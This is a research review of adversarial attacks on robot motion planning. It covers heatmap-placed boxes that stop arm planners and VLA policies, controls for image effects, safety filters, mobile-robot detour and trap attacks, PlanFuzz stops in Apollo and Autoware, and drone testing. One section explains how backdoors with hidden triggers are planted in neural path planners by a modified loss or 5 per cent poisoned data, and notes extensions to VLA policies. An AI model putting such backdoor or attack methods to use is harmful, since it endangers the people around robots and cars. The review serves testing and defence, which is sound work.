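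The attack targeted three planners, RRT, PRM* and BKPIECE. BKPIECE grows one tree from the start and another from the goal, and concentrates on the regions it has explored least. Each planner had 5 seconds per attempt and made 500 attempts with each set of 5-centimetre boxes.

Tang and colleagues compared the heatmap attack with three others. The first placed boxes at random. The second was Wu and colleagues' search, which queried the planner RRT. The third was a version of this search that queried the planner under attack, either PRM* or BKPIECE.

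The table gives planning success rates in per cent. Each cell lists the rate under random placement, then under the more effective of the two searches, then under the heatmap attack.

| Scene | Planner | One box | Three boxes | Five boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RRT | 88 / 89 / 80 | 87 / 76 / 32 | 85 / 53 / 0 |
| 1 | PRM* | 81 / 79 / 81 | 79 / 80 / 39 | 82 / 71 / 0 |
| 1 | BKPIECE | 77 / 72 / 66 | 77 / 68 / 22 | 79 / 51 / 0 |
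| 2 | RRT | 85 / 78 / 71 | 84 / 69 / 59 | 84 / 49 / 0 |
| 2 | PRM* | 78 / 72 / 75 | 80 / 64 / 61 | 75 / 48 / 0 |
| 2 | BKPIECE | 75 / 63 / 62 | 75 / 51 / 37 | 73 / 37 / 0 |
| 3 | RRT | 95 / 92 / 83 | 94 / 79 / 65 | 94 / 54 / 0 |
| 3 | PRM* | 98 / 95 / 71 | 99 / 84 / 47 | 99 / 57 / 0 |
| 3 | BKPIECE | 96 / 92 / 81 | 92 / 64 / 55 | 93 / 40 / 0 |

With five boxes, the heatmap attack reduced the success rate to zero in all nine combinations of scene and planner. The success rate averaged 51 per cent with the better of the two searches and 85 per cent with random placement. Five randomly placed boxes did about as little harm as one, so the positions of the boxes, rather than their number, explain the failures.

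The heatmap attack's lead shrank with fewer boxes and sometimes disappeared. With one box, it reduced the planners' average success rate to 74 per cent, compared with 81 for the better search. Against PRM* in Scene 1, its single box did no better than a random one, and the search that queried PRM* did slightly better than both. Both searches also beat it against PRM* in Scene 2. Its clearest advantage with one box was against PRM* in Scene 3, where it reduced the success rate to 71 per cent, while the searches left it at 95 or more.

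With three boxes, the heatmap attack was ahead in every combination, by 3 to 45 percentage points. The margin was smallest against PRM* in Scene 2, where the rates were 61 and 64 per cent. With 500 attempts each, that difference could be due to chance.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the searches overfit to particular sampling patterns and so miss other routes to the goal. Overfitting to the wrong planner can't be the main reason the searches didn't do better, because Wu and colleagues' search queried RRT itself and five boxes still left RRT with about half its successes. Querying the planner under attack instead of RRT lowered the five-box success rates by only 1 to 4 percentage points. Random variation between runs may have led the searches to poor positions, or the searches may have stopped before finding good ones.

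### Paths that survive the attack

The attack makes the remaining paths worse even before it stops the planner. Using three heatmap boxes instead of one lowered the clearance measure in all nine combinations. For BKPIECE in Scene 3, the measure fell by almost half, and the average planning time rose from 0.5 to 2.1 seconds. This fits how the heatmap works, since it directs the boxes toward roomy configurations and leaves the cramped ones.

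Tang and colleagues also report longer detours and postures closer to a singularity, and their figures mostly support this. Joint movement rose in eight of the nine combinations but fell from 2.8 to 2.3 for RRT in Scene 1. The measure of distance from singularities fell in seven combinations and rose slightly in the other two, both with BKPIECE. Planning time is not a warning sign for PRM*, which normally runs to its time limit.

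These measures exist only for paths the planner finds. When the success rate drops from 80 to 32 per cent, the average covers fewer, and possibly different, paths, so it does not show how any one path changed.

### How many boxes and how much time

Tang and colleagues also counted how many boxes each method needed to lower the success rate to a given level. The table shows the number needed for complete failure, as a range over the three scenes, and the computing time.

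| Method | Boxes, RRT | Boxes, PRM* | Boxes, BKPIECE | Preparation | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 48.4–91.1 | 51.2–93.2 | 39.4–78.0 | None | 0.1 s |
| Wu and colleagues' search, querying RRT | 11.9–12.4 | 10.9–18.4 | 9.3–12.3 | None | 1,225 s |
| Search querying the planner under attack | – | 10.0–16.6 | 8.5–13.2 | None | 3,978 s for PRM*, 1,327 s for BKPIECE |
| Heatmap attack | 4.1–4.9 | 4.4–4.9 | 4.2–4.7 | 1,251 s | 1.3 s |

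The heatmap attack never needed more than five boxes, about half as many as the best search needed in any combination. The number of boxes needed is easier to compare across scenes than a success rate at a fixed number of boxes, because it does not depend on choosing that number well. Small differences between entries mean little, however, because at least one result is inconsistent. For BKPIECE in Scene 3, the heatmap attack needed 4.3 boxes to reduce the planner's success rate to 20 per cent but only 4.2 to reduce it to zero.

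Five small boxes can have this much effect because the arm is thick. If a link is 12 centimetres across, its centre line has to stay at least 6 centimetres from any surface. A 5-centimetre box therefore keeps the centre line out of a region about 17 centimetres wide, with 29 times the volume of the box. Such a link cannot pass between two boxes that are 11 centimetres apart.

The time savings depend on how many tasks share a heatmap. For a single task, the heatmap attack takes 1,253 seconds, slightly longer than Wu and colleagues' search. For 100 tasks that share a heatmap, it takes 23 minutes, compared with 34 hours for the search. If every task had a new scene that required its own heatmap, the heatmap attack would take about 35 hours and save no time.

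### Can one heatmap serve many scenes?

Tang and colleagues state that the heatmap depends on the robot's kinematics and not on the layout of a scene, so a tester can build it once for each type of robot and reuse it indefinitely. Their formulas do not support this. Whether a sampled configuration is valid depends on the obstacles, as does its clearance, which affects its weight. If someone moves the table, the old heatmap still counts configurations that now run into it and leaves out those that have become free.

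A tester could compute the heatmap in an empty room, where the arm can collide only with itself. Such a map would be reusable, but Dupoiron and colleagues report that reachability maps computed without obstacles become inaccurate near them, which is where the attacker most needs accuracy. For instance, an arm can enter a shelf only through its front opening. A map from an empty room spreads heat over the shelf's whole volume, including the places where the boards will be, and doesn't mark the opening as a bottleneck. A box in the opening might stop the arm, but the map doesn't direct the program to put one there.

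The heatmap can still save time within one scene. In a factory cell or a test kitchen where the furniture doesn't move, a single heatmap covers every start and goal. That may be all a tester needs, though it saves less time than Tang and colleagues describe.

The lookup table of a dynamic roadmap is one existing technique that could make the map adaptable. The tester would sample configurations once, without obstacles, and list the configurations in which the robot occupies each voxel. For a new scene, the program would delete the configurations listed under the voxels that obstacles occupy and add up the heat again. It would not have to repeat the collision checks, but it would have to recompute the clearances. The lists would also end the double counting of configurations.

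The other technique is to let a neural network predict the map. Dupoiron and colleagues trained one on reachability maps of a six-joint arm among obstacles. Computing such a map at a resolution of 2 centimetres takes about 90 minutes, because the program tests up to 50 hand orientations in each of two million voxels. The network produces a map from a depth camera's view in an average of 115 milliseconds, on a computer small enough for the robot to carry. The compressed version that runs on the robot gets 95 per cent of the scores within 3 steps of the computed values on a 51-step scale, and most of the error is at the edges of the arm's reach. The network predicts only where the hand can go, so an attacker would have to train a similar one on the space that the whole arm fills.

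### Did the boxes leave a path?

Tang and colleagues' formal definition of success requires that no path remains, but they measured success by timeouts, which cannot confirm this.

With one or three boxes, every planner found a path in at least 22 per cent of its attempts. As long as those attempts shared the same boxes, start and goal, a path existed every time, and each failure was a path the planner missed. By the formal definition, then, none of these attacks succeeded. They did make planning harder, which is useful to know about a planner.

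Only the five-box attacks can have met the definition. In each scene, three planners made 1,500 attempts between them, over about two hours of computing time, without finding a path. If a planner fails in 500 independent attempts, its true success rate is below about 0.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, so it is very unlikely that any of the three would often succeed within five seconds.

Two hours of short attempts are weaker evidence than a single two-hour attempt, because RRT and BKPIECE discard their trees each time they restart. If a tree needs a minute to grow through a gap, it will almost never get through in five seconds, however often the planner tries. RRT-Connect's two-minute searches with the four-joint arm at the shelf show that such cases occur.

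The number of boxes needed to stop the planners is some evidence that the boxes really blocked every path. The three planners search in different ways, yet the heatmap attack stopped all of them with between four and five boxes. In Scene 3, RRT succeeded in 65 per cent of attempts with three boxes and in none with five. Such a sharp drop would be expected if the last box closed the last opening, but it would also occur if that box narrowed the opening so much that the planners' random samples hardly ever hit it. One long run with a planner that concentrates its samples near obstacles could reveal a remaining path, and an infeasibility proof for the first few joints might rule one out.

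The planning times also make it unclear how the failed attempts ended. With three boxes in Scene 1, RRT failed in 68 per cent of attempts. If each failure had lasted the full five seconds, the failures alone would have brought the average to 3.4 seconds, but the reported average is 3.2. Either the average leaves out failed attempts, or some of them ended early, possibly for a reason other than a blocked route. For example, the planner could have failed to find a valid configuration in the goal region to aim for.

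### A trial on a real arm

Tang and colleagues repeated the attack on a real robot arm, a Rokae xMatePro7. The planner used a mesh from an Intel RealSense depth camera as its map, and they used the same mesh to choose where to place the boxes.

Without boxes, the arm moved smoothly to the goal region. With one box, the planner could still succeed, but only by a narrow, less direct path. With three or five boxes, it consistently failed to find a path in the time allowed, and the robot stayed safe by aborting the task.

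This trial shows that someone can carry out the attack with a camera and real boxes. Tang and colleagues do not report how many attempts the planner made, how often it succeeded with one box or how long it searched, so the result cannot be compared with the simulated failure rates. They also do not describe a comparison with randomly placed boxes on the real arm.

They write that the result perfectly matches the complete blockage in simulation. That is true for five boxes, but with three, the simulated planners still succeeded in 22 to 65 per cent of attempts, while the real arm's planner consistently failed. The real workspace may have been more cramped than the simulated scenes, or the number of attempts may have been small. Errors in the mesh could also have contributed. If camera noise adds a centimetre to every side of a 5-centimetre box, the planner has to avoid an object with 2.7 times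 the volume, and a gap between two such boxes shrinks by 2 centimetres. The planner would then find no path through some gaps that the real arm could pass through.

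## Tests on learned planners and robot policies

Tang and colleagues also tested their boxes on two vision-language-action (VLA) policies, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements, without a motion planner. Both policies failed every time with five heatmap boxes in the scene. RRT, PRM* and BKPIECE had also failed every time, but a VLA policy can fail for reasons that do not apply to a planner.

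### How a VLA policy differs from a planner

Conventional robots have separate components for perception, planning and control, whereas a VLA policy learns a single mapping from observations to actions (*VoxelSBFL*, 2026). The policy receives the current camera images, the arm's position and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs a short series of commands. The arm carries them out, and the cycle repeats with new images. One well-known policy, π0, originally produced 50 commands at a time.

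Unlike a planner, a VLA policy has no collision checker. It avoids obstacles only if it has learned to do so from its training data, typically demonstrations.

A VLA policy also has no equivalent of a planner's failure message. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) describes a test in which six trained policies received an empty instruction. All six started moving in every episode, and five completed some task in 30 to 94 per cent of episodes. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) gave eight policies impossible tasks, such as fetching an object that was not in the scene, and compared each attempt with the same policy's attempt at a possible version. Policies that failed the impossible task often still headed for the original target, so failure did not show that a policy had detected the problem.

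Most VLA policies keep moving the arm until the task is complete or time runs out. *RationalVLA* (2025) instead trains a policy to reject commands that the robot cannot carry out, and the controller in *ASCII Art Turns LLMs into VLA Controllers* (2026) can output "BLOCKED" when obstacles close every path.

### Heatmap boxes in front of OpenVLA and π0.5

Tang and colleagues tested two policies, OpenVLA and π0.5, with the same four kinds of placement. One search queried RRT and the other PRM*, but neither the searches nor the heatmap attack queried the policies. The table gives success rates in per cent.

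| Policy | Placement of the boxes | One box | Three boxes | Five boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Random | 46 | 44 | 43 |
| OpenVLA | Search querying RRT | 36 | 19 | 0 |
| OpenVLA | Search querying PRM* | 36 | 18 | 0 |
| OpenVLA | Heatmap | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | Random | 59 | 58 | 52 |
| π0.5 | Search querying RRT | 51 | 43 | 0 |
| π0.5 | Search querying PRM* | 50 | 39 | 0 |
| π0.5 | Heatmap | 47 | 14 | 0 |

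With one box, the heatmap attack outperformed the searches by only 2 to 4 percentage points. With three boxes, it reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero and π0.5's to 14 per cent.

The arm also behaved differently under a VLA policy than under a planner. It often slowed and hesitated near a box, drifted into it, and then swung back and forth or got stuck. Boxes that would only leave a planner-driven arm idle can therefore cause a collision under a VLA policy.

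Tang and colleagues do not report how often the two policies succeed without boxes, so OpenVLA's 46 per cent success rate with one random box could be its normal level or a steep drop. They also do not describe the policies' tasks or say whether they trained the policies for these scenes. Such training can make a large difference to how well a VLA policy performs.

### Blocked paths or unfamiliar images?

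Tang and colleagues attribute the result to geometry. Planners and policies control the same arm in the same space, so boxes that close the bottlenecks should stop both. But a box also changes the camera image. If the image no longer resembles the training data, the policy may output poor commands even when the box is not in the way.

Blocked paths alone are unlikely to explain the figures. With five boxes, the planners that the searches queried still succeeded in about half of their attempts or more, but the same search methods reduced both VLA policies' success rates to zero. If the policies faced the same scenes, a collision-free path often existed when they failed.

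The random boxes, which had the same size and came from the same search region, help to test the other explanation. Increasing their number from one to five lowered OpenVLA's success rate by only 2 percentage points and π0.5's by 6, so extra boxes in the image did little harm by themselves. With five boxes, π0.5 succeeded 52 per cent of the time under random placement and never under adversarial placement, and this difference must come from where the boxes stood.

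However, a box's position affects the image as well as the available paths. A box between the hand and the target is more likely to hide the target from a camera or fill a wrist camera's view. Random placement therefore can't fully separate the two explanations. It also can't show how much harm the first box did, because there was no test without boxes.

A better control would use objects that are just as visible but block nothing. In a simulator, a tester can leave the attack boxes in the camera images but let the arm pass through them. The policy then receives the same images as in the attack until the arm enters a box. If the policy still fails, the images are the likely cause. Success suggests that the failure in the attack came from contact with the boxes. The tester can also keep the boxes solid but remove them from the images, to find out how often the policy's usual movement would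 hit them.

With a real arm, the tester could put boxes just outside the volume the arm swept during a recorded successful movement, about as far from the camera as the attack boxes. Any additional failures would then have to come from the policy's response to the boxes.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, used a similar control to study mirrors, which are physical obstacles but also show confusing images. They replaced each upright mirror with a non-reflective panel of the same shape. In 120 matched trials with two mirrors, one policy failed with the mirrors but succeeded with the panels in 25 trials, and did the reverse in two. For a second policy, the figures were 42 and three. Among cases where a robot succeeded with no object and with the panels but failed with the mirrors, 50 to 88 per cent of the failures involved no contact with a mirror or panel,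 depending on the policy and the number of mirrors. An image alone can therefore make a policy fail. But a mirror shows a second copy of the target, so a plain box may be much less confusing.

### Everyday objects on the table

Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025), in *Distracted Robot*, added household objects instead of calculated boxes. They generated 6,000 simulated scenes with 1 to 12 objects in random positions. They kept a gap around the target and discarded scenes in which more than half of it was hidden.

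In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) placed 6 to 15 objects inside the volume that the robot had swept in a demonstration, so the robot had to find a different movement. They did this for 80 tasks in simulated offices, studies and kitchens. They also used a motion planner to produce demonstrations in similarly cluttered scenes, which shows that such scenes often have a solution.

| Test | Policy | Success without added objects | Success with added objects | Success with added objects and no collision |
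|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasouli and colleagues | OpenVLA | 53% | 26% | 7% |
| Rasouli and colleagues | SpatialVLA | 59% | 24% | 8% |
| Rasouli and colleagues | π0 | 71% | 47% | 9% |
| Rasouli and colleagues | CogACT | 74% | 48% | 10% |
| Li and colleagues | X-VLA | 50% | 40% | 28% |
| Li and colleagues | π0 | 60% | 47% | 33% |
| Li and colleagues | π0.5 | 70% | 61% | 48% |

The last column is not comparable between the two studies. Rasouli and colleagues counted any contact with an added object as a collision. Li and colleagues counted such contact only if the object moved by more than a centimetre or turned by more than about 6 degrees, but they also counted forceful contact with furniture.

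Rasouli and colleagues' scenes give some support to both explanations. Some robots made recognition errors, such as picking up a screwdriver instead of a spoon. The four policies in the table also hit something in 59 to 87 per cent of scenes. At least one of three policies completed the task in about 67 per cent of scenes, though sometimes after a collision, but the best of the three did so in only 48 per cent. Many failures therefore occurred in scenes where the task was possible.

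In Li and colleagues' test, π0.5 lost only 9 points, although the scenes had more objects than Tang and colleagues' and the objects stood directly in the demonstrated path. One possible reason is that a robot can push a bottle aside, unlike a fixed box, and still complete the task. Another is that Li and colleagues had trained the policies partly on cluttered scenes.

In a separate test of the effect of training, a copy of π0.5 trained on 8,000 demonstrations from scenes without added objects succeeded in 24 per cent of cluttered episodes. Another copy, trained on 8,000 demonstrations from cluttered scenes, succeeded in 55 per cent on the same 12 tasks. Blocked paths cannot explain this difference, because both copies faced the same kinds of obstacles.

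The appearance of particular objects mattered little once training included clutter. When Li and colleagues tested π0.5 with kinds of obstacles absent from its training data, its success rate fell by less than one point. This suggests that the copy trained without clutter mainly lacked practice in moving around objects. *Affordance Field Intervention* (2025) similarly describes VLA policies that keep following memorised movements when the scene changes. A box in the path of a memorised movement can stop such a policy even if there is plenty of room to go round it and the image is easy to interpret.

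### Steering the hand around an obstacle

If a policy fails because it runs into things, correcting its movements should help even without changing the kind of images it receives. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *VLSA* with SafeLIBERO, a set of 16 simulated tasks. Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target and one with an obstacle in the robot's path.

Their program adds a safety filter between the policy and the arm. A vision-language model names the object that the robot is most likely to hit, and depth cameras locate it. The filter then encloses the object in one ellipsoid and the hand in another, and looks for the smallest change to the policy's command that keeps the two apart:

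u_safe = arg min over u of ‖u − u_VLA‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −10h

Here u_VLA is the policy's command and h is the distance between the ellipsoids. The condition limits how fast the hand may approach the object. The limit is half a metre per second at a distance of 5 centimetres and falls to zero as the gap closes.

Without the filter, π0.5 completed 58 per cent of episodes but avoided collisions in only 17 per cent. With it, the robot completed 68 per cent and avoided collisions in 69 per cent. The 10-point gain in completion shows that contact had caused some of the failures and that a way round the obstacle often existed. In some unfiltered runs, the arm knocked over the obstacle, which then hid the target.

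Hu and colleagues found that the filter could push the hand into positions that were rare in the training data, such as unusually high ones, and the policy did not recover. Their guarantee covers only the hand, so the robot's elbow can still hit a box.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, added obstacles that move across the workspace for a second and a half. Averaged over four groups of tasks, π0.5 hit something in 76 per cent of these episodes. A filter that located the obstacle only once, at the start, lowered the rate to 71 per cent, and one that kept track of the obstacle lowered it to 27 per cent. Fewer collisions did not always lead to more completed tasks. In long tasks with a stationary obstacle in the path, the tracking filter reduced collisions from 84 to 40 per cent of episodes, but the success rate also fell, from 47 to 35 per cent.

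Training can produce some of the same avoidance without a filter. Hu and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, avoided collisions in 6 to 20 per cent of episodes, depending on the task group. *SafeDojo* (2026) trained the same model on scenes with obstacles near the target, then tested it with obstacles in its path. It avoided collisions in an average of 71 per cent of episodes, although the two studies may count collisions differently.

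### Neural motion planners

Some learned systems do the same job as a motion planner. They receive a goal configuration instead of a written instruction and learn from paths that a conventional planner has computed. *Deep Reactive Policy* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained one such network, IMPACT, on 10 million simulated paths. IMPACT receives the room as a point cloud, a set of measured positions on the surfaces of objects. The points carry no colour, so an obstacle's unfamiliar colour or pattern cannot cause an error, though an unfamiliar shape might.

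In stationary scenes, IMPACT reached its goal without a collision in 85 per cent of trials. When an obstacle suddenly appeared ahead of the arm, it succeeded in 86 per cent. Between the same two conditions, the success rate fell from 51 to 33 per cent for NeuralMP, an earlier network, and from 83 to 59 per cent for cuRobo, a conventional planner. When obstacles kept moving, IMPACT succeeded in only 32 per cent of trials. Adding a module that shifts the goal away from approaching objects raised this to 76 per cent.

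Yang and colleagues also tested goals that an obstacle made unreachable. A trial counted as a success if the arm came as close as possible without touching anything. IMPACT succeeded in 67 per cent of these trials, while cuRobo and NeuralMP never did. The training data included unreachable goals, with demonstrations in which the arm stopped just short of the obstacle. A network can therefore learn a safe response to an infeasible task, but the operator cannot tell from the arm stopping short that no path exists.

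### Backdoors planted during training

An attacker who can interfere with a neural network's training can make the network respond to an object that blocks nothing. Xiong and Jagannathan (2024), in *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations*, demonstrated this with planners that use a neural network to guide the search for a route across a map. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, in this case a small object on the map, such as a square. With the trigger present, the planner sent the robot to the wrong place, trapped it in one area or made it waste energy by travelling back and forth.

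One way to plant the backdoor is to change what the network learns to minimise:

L = L_normal − λ φ(f(M′))

L_normal measures how far the planner's paths deviate from good examples on ordinary maps. M′ is a map with the trigger, f(M′) is the path the planner returns for it, and φ is positive when this path shows the behaviour the attacker wants. The weight λ sets how strongly training rewards that behaviour. The network learns to plan well on ordinary maps and to produce the attacker's chosen behaviour on maps with the trigger.

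An attacker who doesn't control the training process can instead add false examples to the training data. Xiong and Jagannathan found that it was enough for 5 per cent of the data to be false. With either method, the trigger worked on at least 94 per cent of new maps on average, while paths on ordinary maps became at most about 3 per cent longer. After further training on clean data, one of the backdoors still worked at least 85 per cent of the time. Searching for the trigger could reveal a backdoor only if the defender already knew which misbehaviour to look for.

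This attack requires access to training because an untampered planner treats the square as a small, harmless obstacle and goes round it. The link between the square and the misbehaviour exists only in the network's learned parameters, so rearranging objects in the room after training cannot create it. Once the backdoor is in place, anyone who knows the trigger can set it off. *AttackVLA* (2025) extends the idea to VLA policies, with a trigger that combines a physical object and a phrase in the instruction.

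In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the attacker computes the pattern for a printed patch from the policy's gradients or from its outputs when queried, without altering its training. The heatmap attack needs neither gradients nor queries.

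## Mobile robots, drones and cars: tests and incidents

A wheeled robot in a warehouse usually plans its route on a flat grid, which is small enough for a computer to search completely. A*, a standard algorithm for this, examines the cells of the grid in order of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the length of the best route found so far from the start to cell n, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance from there to the goal. If the estimate is never too high, A* finds the shortest route on the grid or correctly reports that none exists. Obstacles therefore can't make A* miss a route on its grid, as they can with an arm's sampling-based planner. Attacks on mobile robots, drones and cars mostly exploit detours, reactions to nearby objects and safety margins.

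### The longest detour from one obstacle

Szvoren and colleagues look for the single obstacle that delays a robot most while leaving it a route to its goal. Their program works in four steps:

1. Run A* to find the robot's original route.
2. Put an obstacle at one step of that route and run A* again.
3. Record the length of the new route, then repeat with the obstacle at each of the other steps.
4. Add the obstacle that produced the longest route to the robot's cost map.

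An obstacle that leaves the original route free can't cause a detour, so the program can ignore most of the map. Interdiction is hard in general, but with only one obstacle to place, the program has a short list of positions to test. The search is not exhaustive, because it tests only positions along the route, and an obstacle slightly to one side might block both the original route and the best alternative.

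The program runs as a malicious node (a software component) in the Robot Operating System (ROS), alongside the robot's normal software. The robot starts moving while the node is still computing, so it may pass the chosen place before the obstacle appears on its map. An obstacle near the start of the route also tends to delay the robot less, because the robot can change course with little backtracking.

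In simulation, a small wheeled robot drove from the centre of a warehouse to 23 destinations, three times with the attack and three times without. The attack delayed it by an average of 17.8 seconds, or 36 per cent. The attack mostly placed obstacles in narrow passages and at corners. It succeeded in 91.3 per cent of cases. In the others, the obstacle appeared too late or in a poor position.

Szvoren and colleagues then tried the attack on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, in three small layouts.

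| Layout | Average delay | Increase in travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 10.1 seconds | 86% |
| T-wall | 1.6 seconds | 10% |
| Turn | 0.2 seconds | 2% |

Only the percentage increase in the tunnel was greater on the real robot than in simulation, although the paper describes the real robot's delays in general as even more pronounced. Over all three layouts, its delay averaged 4 seconds, or 32 per cent. The paper counts every attack on the Go1 as a success, including those in the turn, where a difference of 0.2 seconds over three runs could easily be chance.

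The obstacle existed only on the robot's map, so the trial showed how a real robot responds to false data. It did not test whether someone could cause the same delay with a physical object, which the robot's sensors would have to detect in time and at the right size.

### Attackers that move

If a robot reacts to whatever is nearby, an attacker can force it off course without touching it by moving around it. In *Learning-based Intelligent Attack against Mobile Robots with Obstacle-avoidance*, Li, He and colleagues (2019) use a second robot that poses as an obstacle and drives the target robot into a trap, such as a pothole, a cage or an area without radio contact.

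One of the avoidance methods they attack is the artificial potential field, which makes obstacles repel the robot. When an obstacle comes within a distance ρ₀, the robot adds to its velocity the term

u_rep = k (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀) ∇ρ / ρ²

where ρ is the distance to the obstacle, k sets the strength of the reaction, and ∇ρ points directly away from the obstacle. If the robot starts to react at 2 metres, an obstacle half a metre away pushes it 12 times as hard as one a metre away. By choosing where to stand, the attacker controls both the direction and the strength of the push.

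The attacker doesn't know this formula, so it learns the victim's behaviour by experiment:

1. It approaches from straight ahead until the victim turns, which reveals how far the victim can detect obstacles.
2. It approaches from each side at that distance, which reveals the angle that the victim's sensors cover.
3. It records the straight lines along which the victim heads for its goal after each disturbance, and estimates the goal from the point where they meet.
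4. It moves to random positions within the detection area and records how the victim's position and heading change. A statistical model, support vector regression, then learns to predict these reactions.

The attacker samples positions it could move to next, predicts how the victim would react to each, and moves to the one that should bring the victim closest to the trap. In a "hands-off" version, the attacker stands still as long as the victim is getting closer to the trap anyway. Li and colleagues designed this version partly because an obstacle that stays close to the victim for a long time might raise an alarm.

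In simulations with the trap in the same place, the victim travelled 5.5 metres to reach it under the standard attack and 6.6 metres under the hands-off attack, though according to the captions the victims used different avoidance methods. A cruder attacker, which kept appearing on one side without choosing its positions carefully, could not keep control of the victim.

Li and colleagues assume that the attacker can move faster than the victim and observe it without error, and that the victim has no defence against this kind of attack. These assumptions favour the attacker, but a trap may still not work in some places if the victim can't move sideways. The 2019 version contains only simulations, but the abstract of a later version, *Intelligent Physical Attack Against Mobile Robots With Obstacle-Avoidance*, reports real-life experiments as well.

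In *White-Box and Black-Box Adversarial Attacks to Obstacle Avoidance in Mobile Robots*, Rañó and Christensen (2023) compare two ways of controlling such an attacker. Their white-box method models both robots as one dynamical system and computes all the attacker's commands in advance. This control is open-loop, meaning the attacker does not adjust to what the victim actually does. Their black-box method uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to produce closed-loop control that responds to the victim as it moves. Both methods found successful attacks.

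A closed-loop attacker should work better outside simulation than one that follows precomputed commands, because it can correct its position when the victim doesn't move as the model predicts. If the victim turns slightly later than predicted, the precomputed commands put the attacker in the wrong place from then on.

In the trap attack, the robot can still find a path, unlike an arm whose planner has been attacked. Each movement is a reasonable response to an obstacle, but the whole sequence causes harm. A test of single planning attempts would miss this, so a tester has to run the robot long enough to see where it ends up, as Vemprala and Kapoor did with their drones.

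### Roadside objects that stop a driverless car

An attacker can also stop a self-driving car with stationary objects that don't block its path. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) presents PlanFuzz, a tool for finding such cases. PlanFuzz tests the behavioural planner, which decides whether the car should keep going, stop or change lanes before other software works out the exact path.

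A tool that looks for unnecessary stops needs a definition of "unnecessary", since a car should stop for a box in its lane. Wan and colleagues use rules that they call planning invariants. For a car following its lane, the rule has the form

if every added object is harmless, then the planner must not stop

A box or a parked bicycle counts as harmless if it stands entirely off the road. Another vehicle is harmless if it is following the car, or if it stays in another lane and shows no intention of entering the car's lane. PlanFuzz then searches for a set of harmless objects that makes the planner break the rule:

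1. It starts from a moment in a simulated drive during which the planner behaves normally.
2. It adds objects at random, then moves any that break the constraints to the nearest permitted place. For example, it moves a box in the lane to just outside the edge.
3. It runs the planner's code and measures how close the planner came to a wrong decision.
4. It varies the most promising sets of objects and repeats the process until the planner breaks the rule or the search stops making progress.

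The measurement in step 3 requires white-box access because the planner outputs only a decision such as "go" or "stop", which doesn't indicate where the search should move a box. PlanFuzz therefore reads the numbers that the code compares to reach that decision. If the planner stops when the free width falls below 2.11 metres, a scene with 2.3 metres left is closer to a failure than one with 2.6.

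Wan and colleagues tested PlanFuzz on two versions of Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, and one of Autoware, both open-source systems that can drive real cars. PlanFuzz found nine vulnerabilities, seven of which can make the car stop permanently. It took 46 seconds on average to find each one. The average rose to 208 seconds without the distance measure and to 165 seconds without the step that moves objects to permitted places. A general-purpose tool for testing software with random inputs found none of the nine in 24 hours.

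Simple arithmetic explains one of the failures in Apollo. The planner keeps 0.4 metres away from roadside objects, and its default car is 2.11 metres wide. If a box stands just outside each edge of a 2.7-metre lane, the planner calculates a usable width of

2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres

The car's planner treats the lane as blocked, although the car would fit between the boxes with about 30 centimetres to spare on each side. On a single-lane road, the car stops there permanently. The boxes can be staggered by up to 5 metres along the road.

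Autoware keeps 1.2 metres away from the boxes, so they can stand much farther from the road. In a 2.7-metre lane, each can be more than 80 centimetres outside the lane's edge. In a simulation of this attack, the car stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. Wan and colleagues confirmed from the code that the car would never move on.

Other failures come from misjudging what nearby objects are about to do. At a junction with stop signs, Apollo lets vehicles that arrived earlier go first. It counts any bicycle within 5 metres of the centre of a lane as waiting at the junction, even one parked off the road, so two parked bicycles are enough to keep the car waiting forever. An attacker in another car can also prevent Apollo from changing lanes by following closely behind, because the planner treats the attacker's car as if it were in the empty adjacent lane.

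Wan and colleagues also collected data with a real car, a cardboard box and a rubbish bin in a car park. For safety, a person drove the car, and the researchers fed the recorded laser measurements to Autoware. Autoware detected both objects correctly and output a decision to stop in every frame. This shows that the failure also occurs with real sensor data, although no self-driving car stopped in the test.

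In these stops, the lane was passable, but no path met the planner's own safety rule. The stops therefore don't fit neatly into either of the two main kinds of planning failure, in which no feasible path exists or the planner misses one it would have accepted. More computing time would not help, but an engineer could find the cause by reducing the safety margin and running the planner again.

Only one of the nine vulnerabilities is likely to be a programming error that a patch could fix. The other eight come from cautious settings or rules, and relaxing them could make the car less safe. Passing 30 centimetres from a box may be reasonable at walking pace but not at 50 kilometres per hour. Wan and colleagues therefore suggest margins that shrink as the car slows down, though they leave the design to future work. They also suggest detecting suspicious arrangements of roadside objects.

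Sadeghi and colleagues' attack on driving planners alters the traffic data the planner receives, for example by making another vehicle disappear for a time, and involves no added objects. Their program first hides each vehicle in turn to find which ones the car would hit if it didn't detect them. It then shortens the disappearance until it is just long enough to cause a crash. Finally, it restores some of the missing detections at random, keeping changes that raise the score for perception quality as long as the car still crashes.

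The program found such errors in five simulated traffic scenarios. These errors make the map wrong and lead to collisions, whereas PlanFuzz looks for needless stops. They also show that a high average perception score does not guarantee safe planning. But the program does not identify what would produce the errors on a real road, so it is more a test of the software than a plan for an attack.

### Drone competitions

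Since 2024, researchers have competed to write the best program for placing boxes in a simulated drone's way. ICST's *UAV Testing Competition* describes the 2026 edition, which a software-testing conference (ICST) and a workshop (SBFT) organised together. The programs test an obstacle-avoidance system for PX4, an open-source autopilot. They choose the sizes and positions of the boxes to try to make the drone crash or stray far from its planned route.

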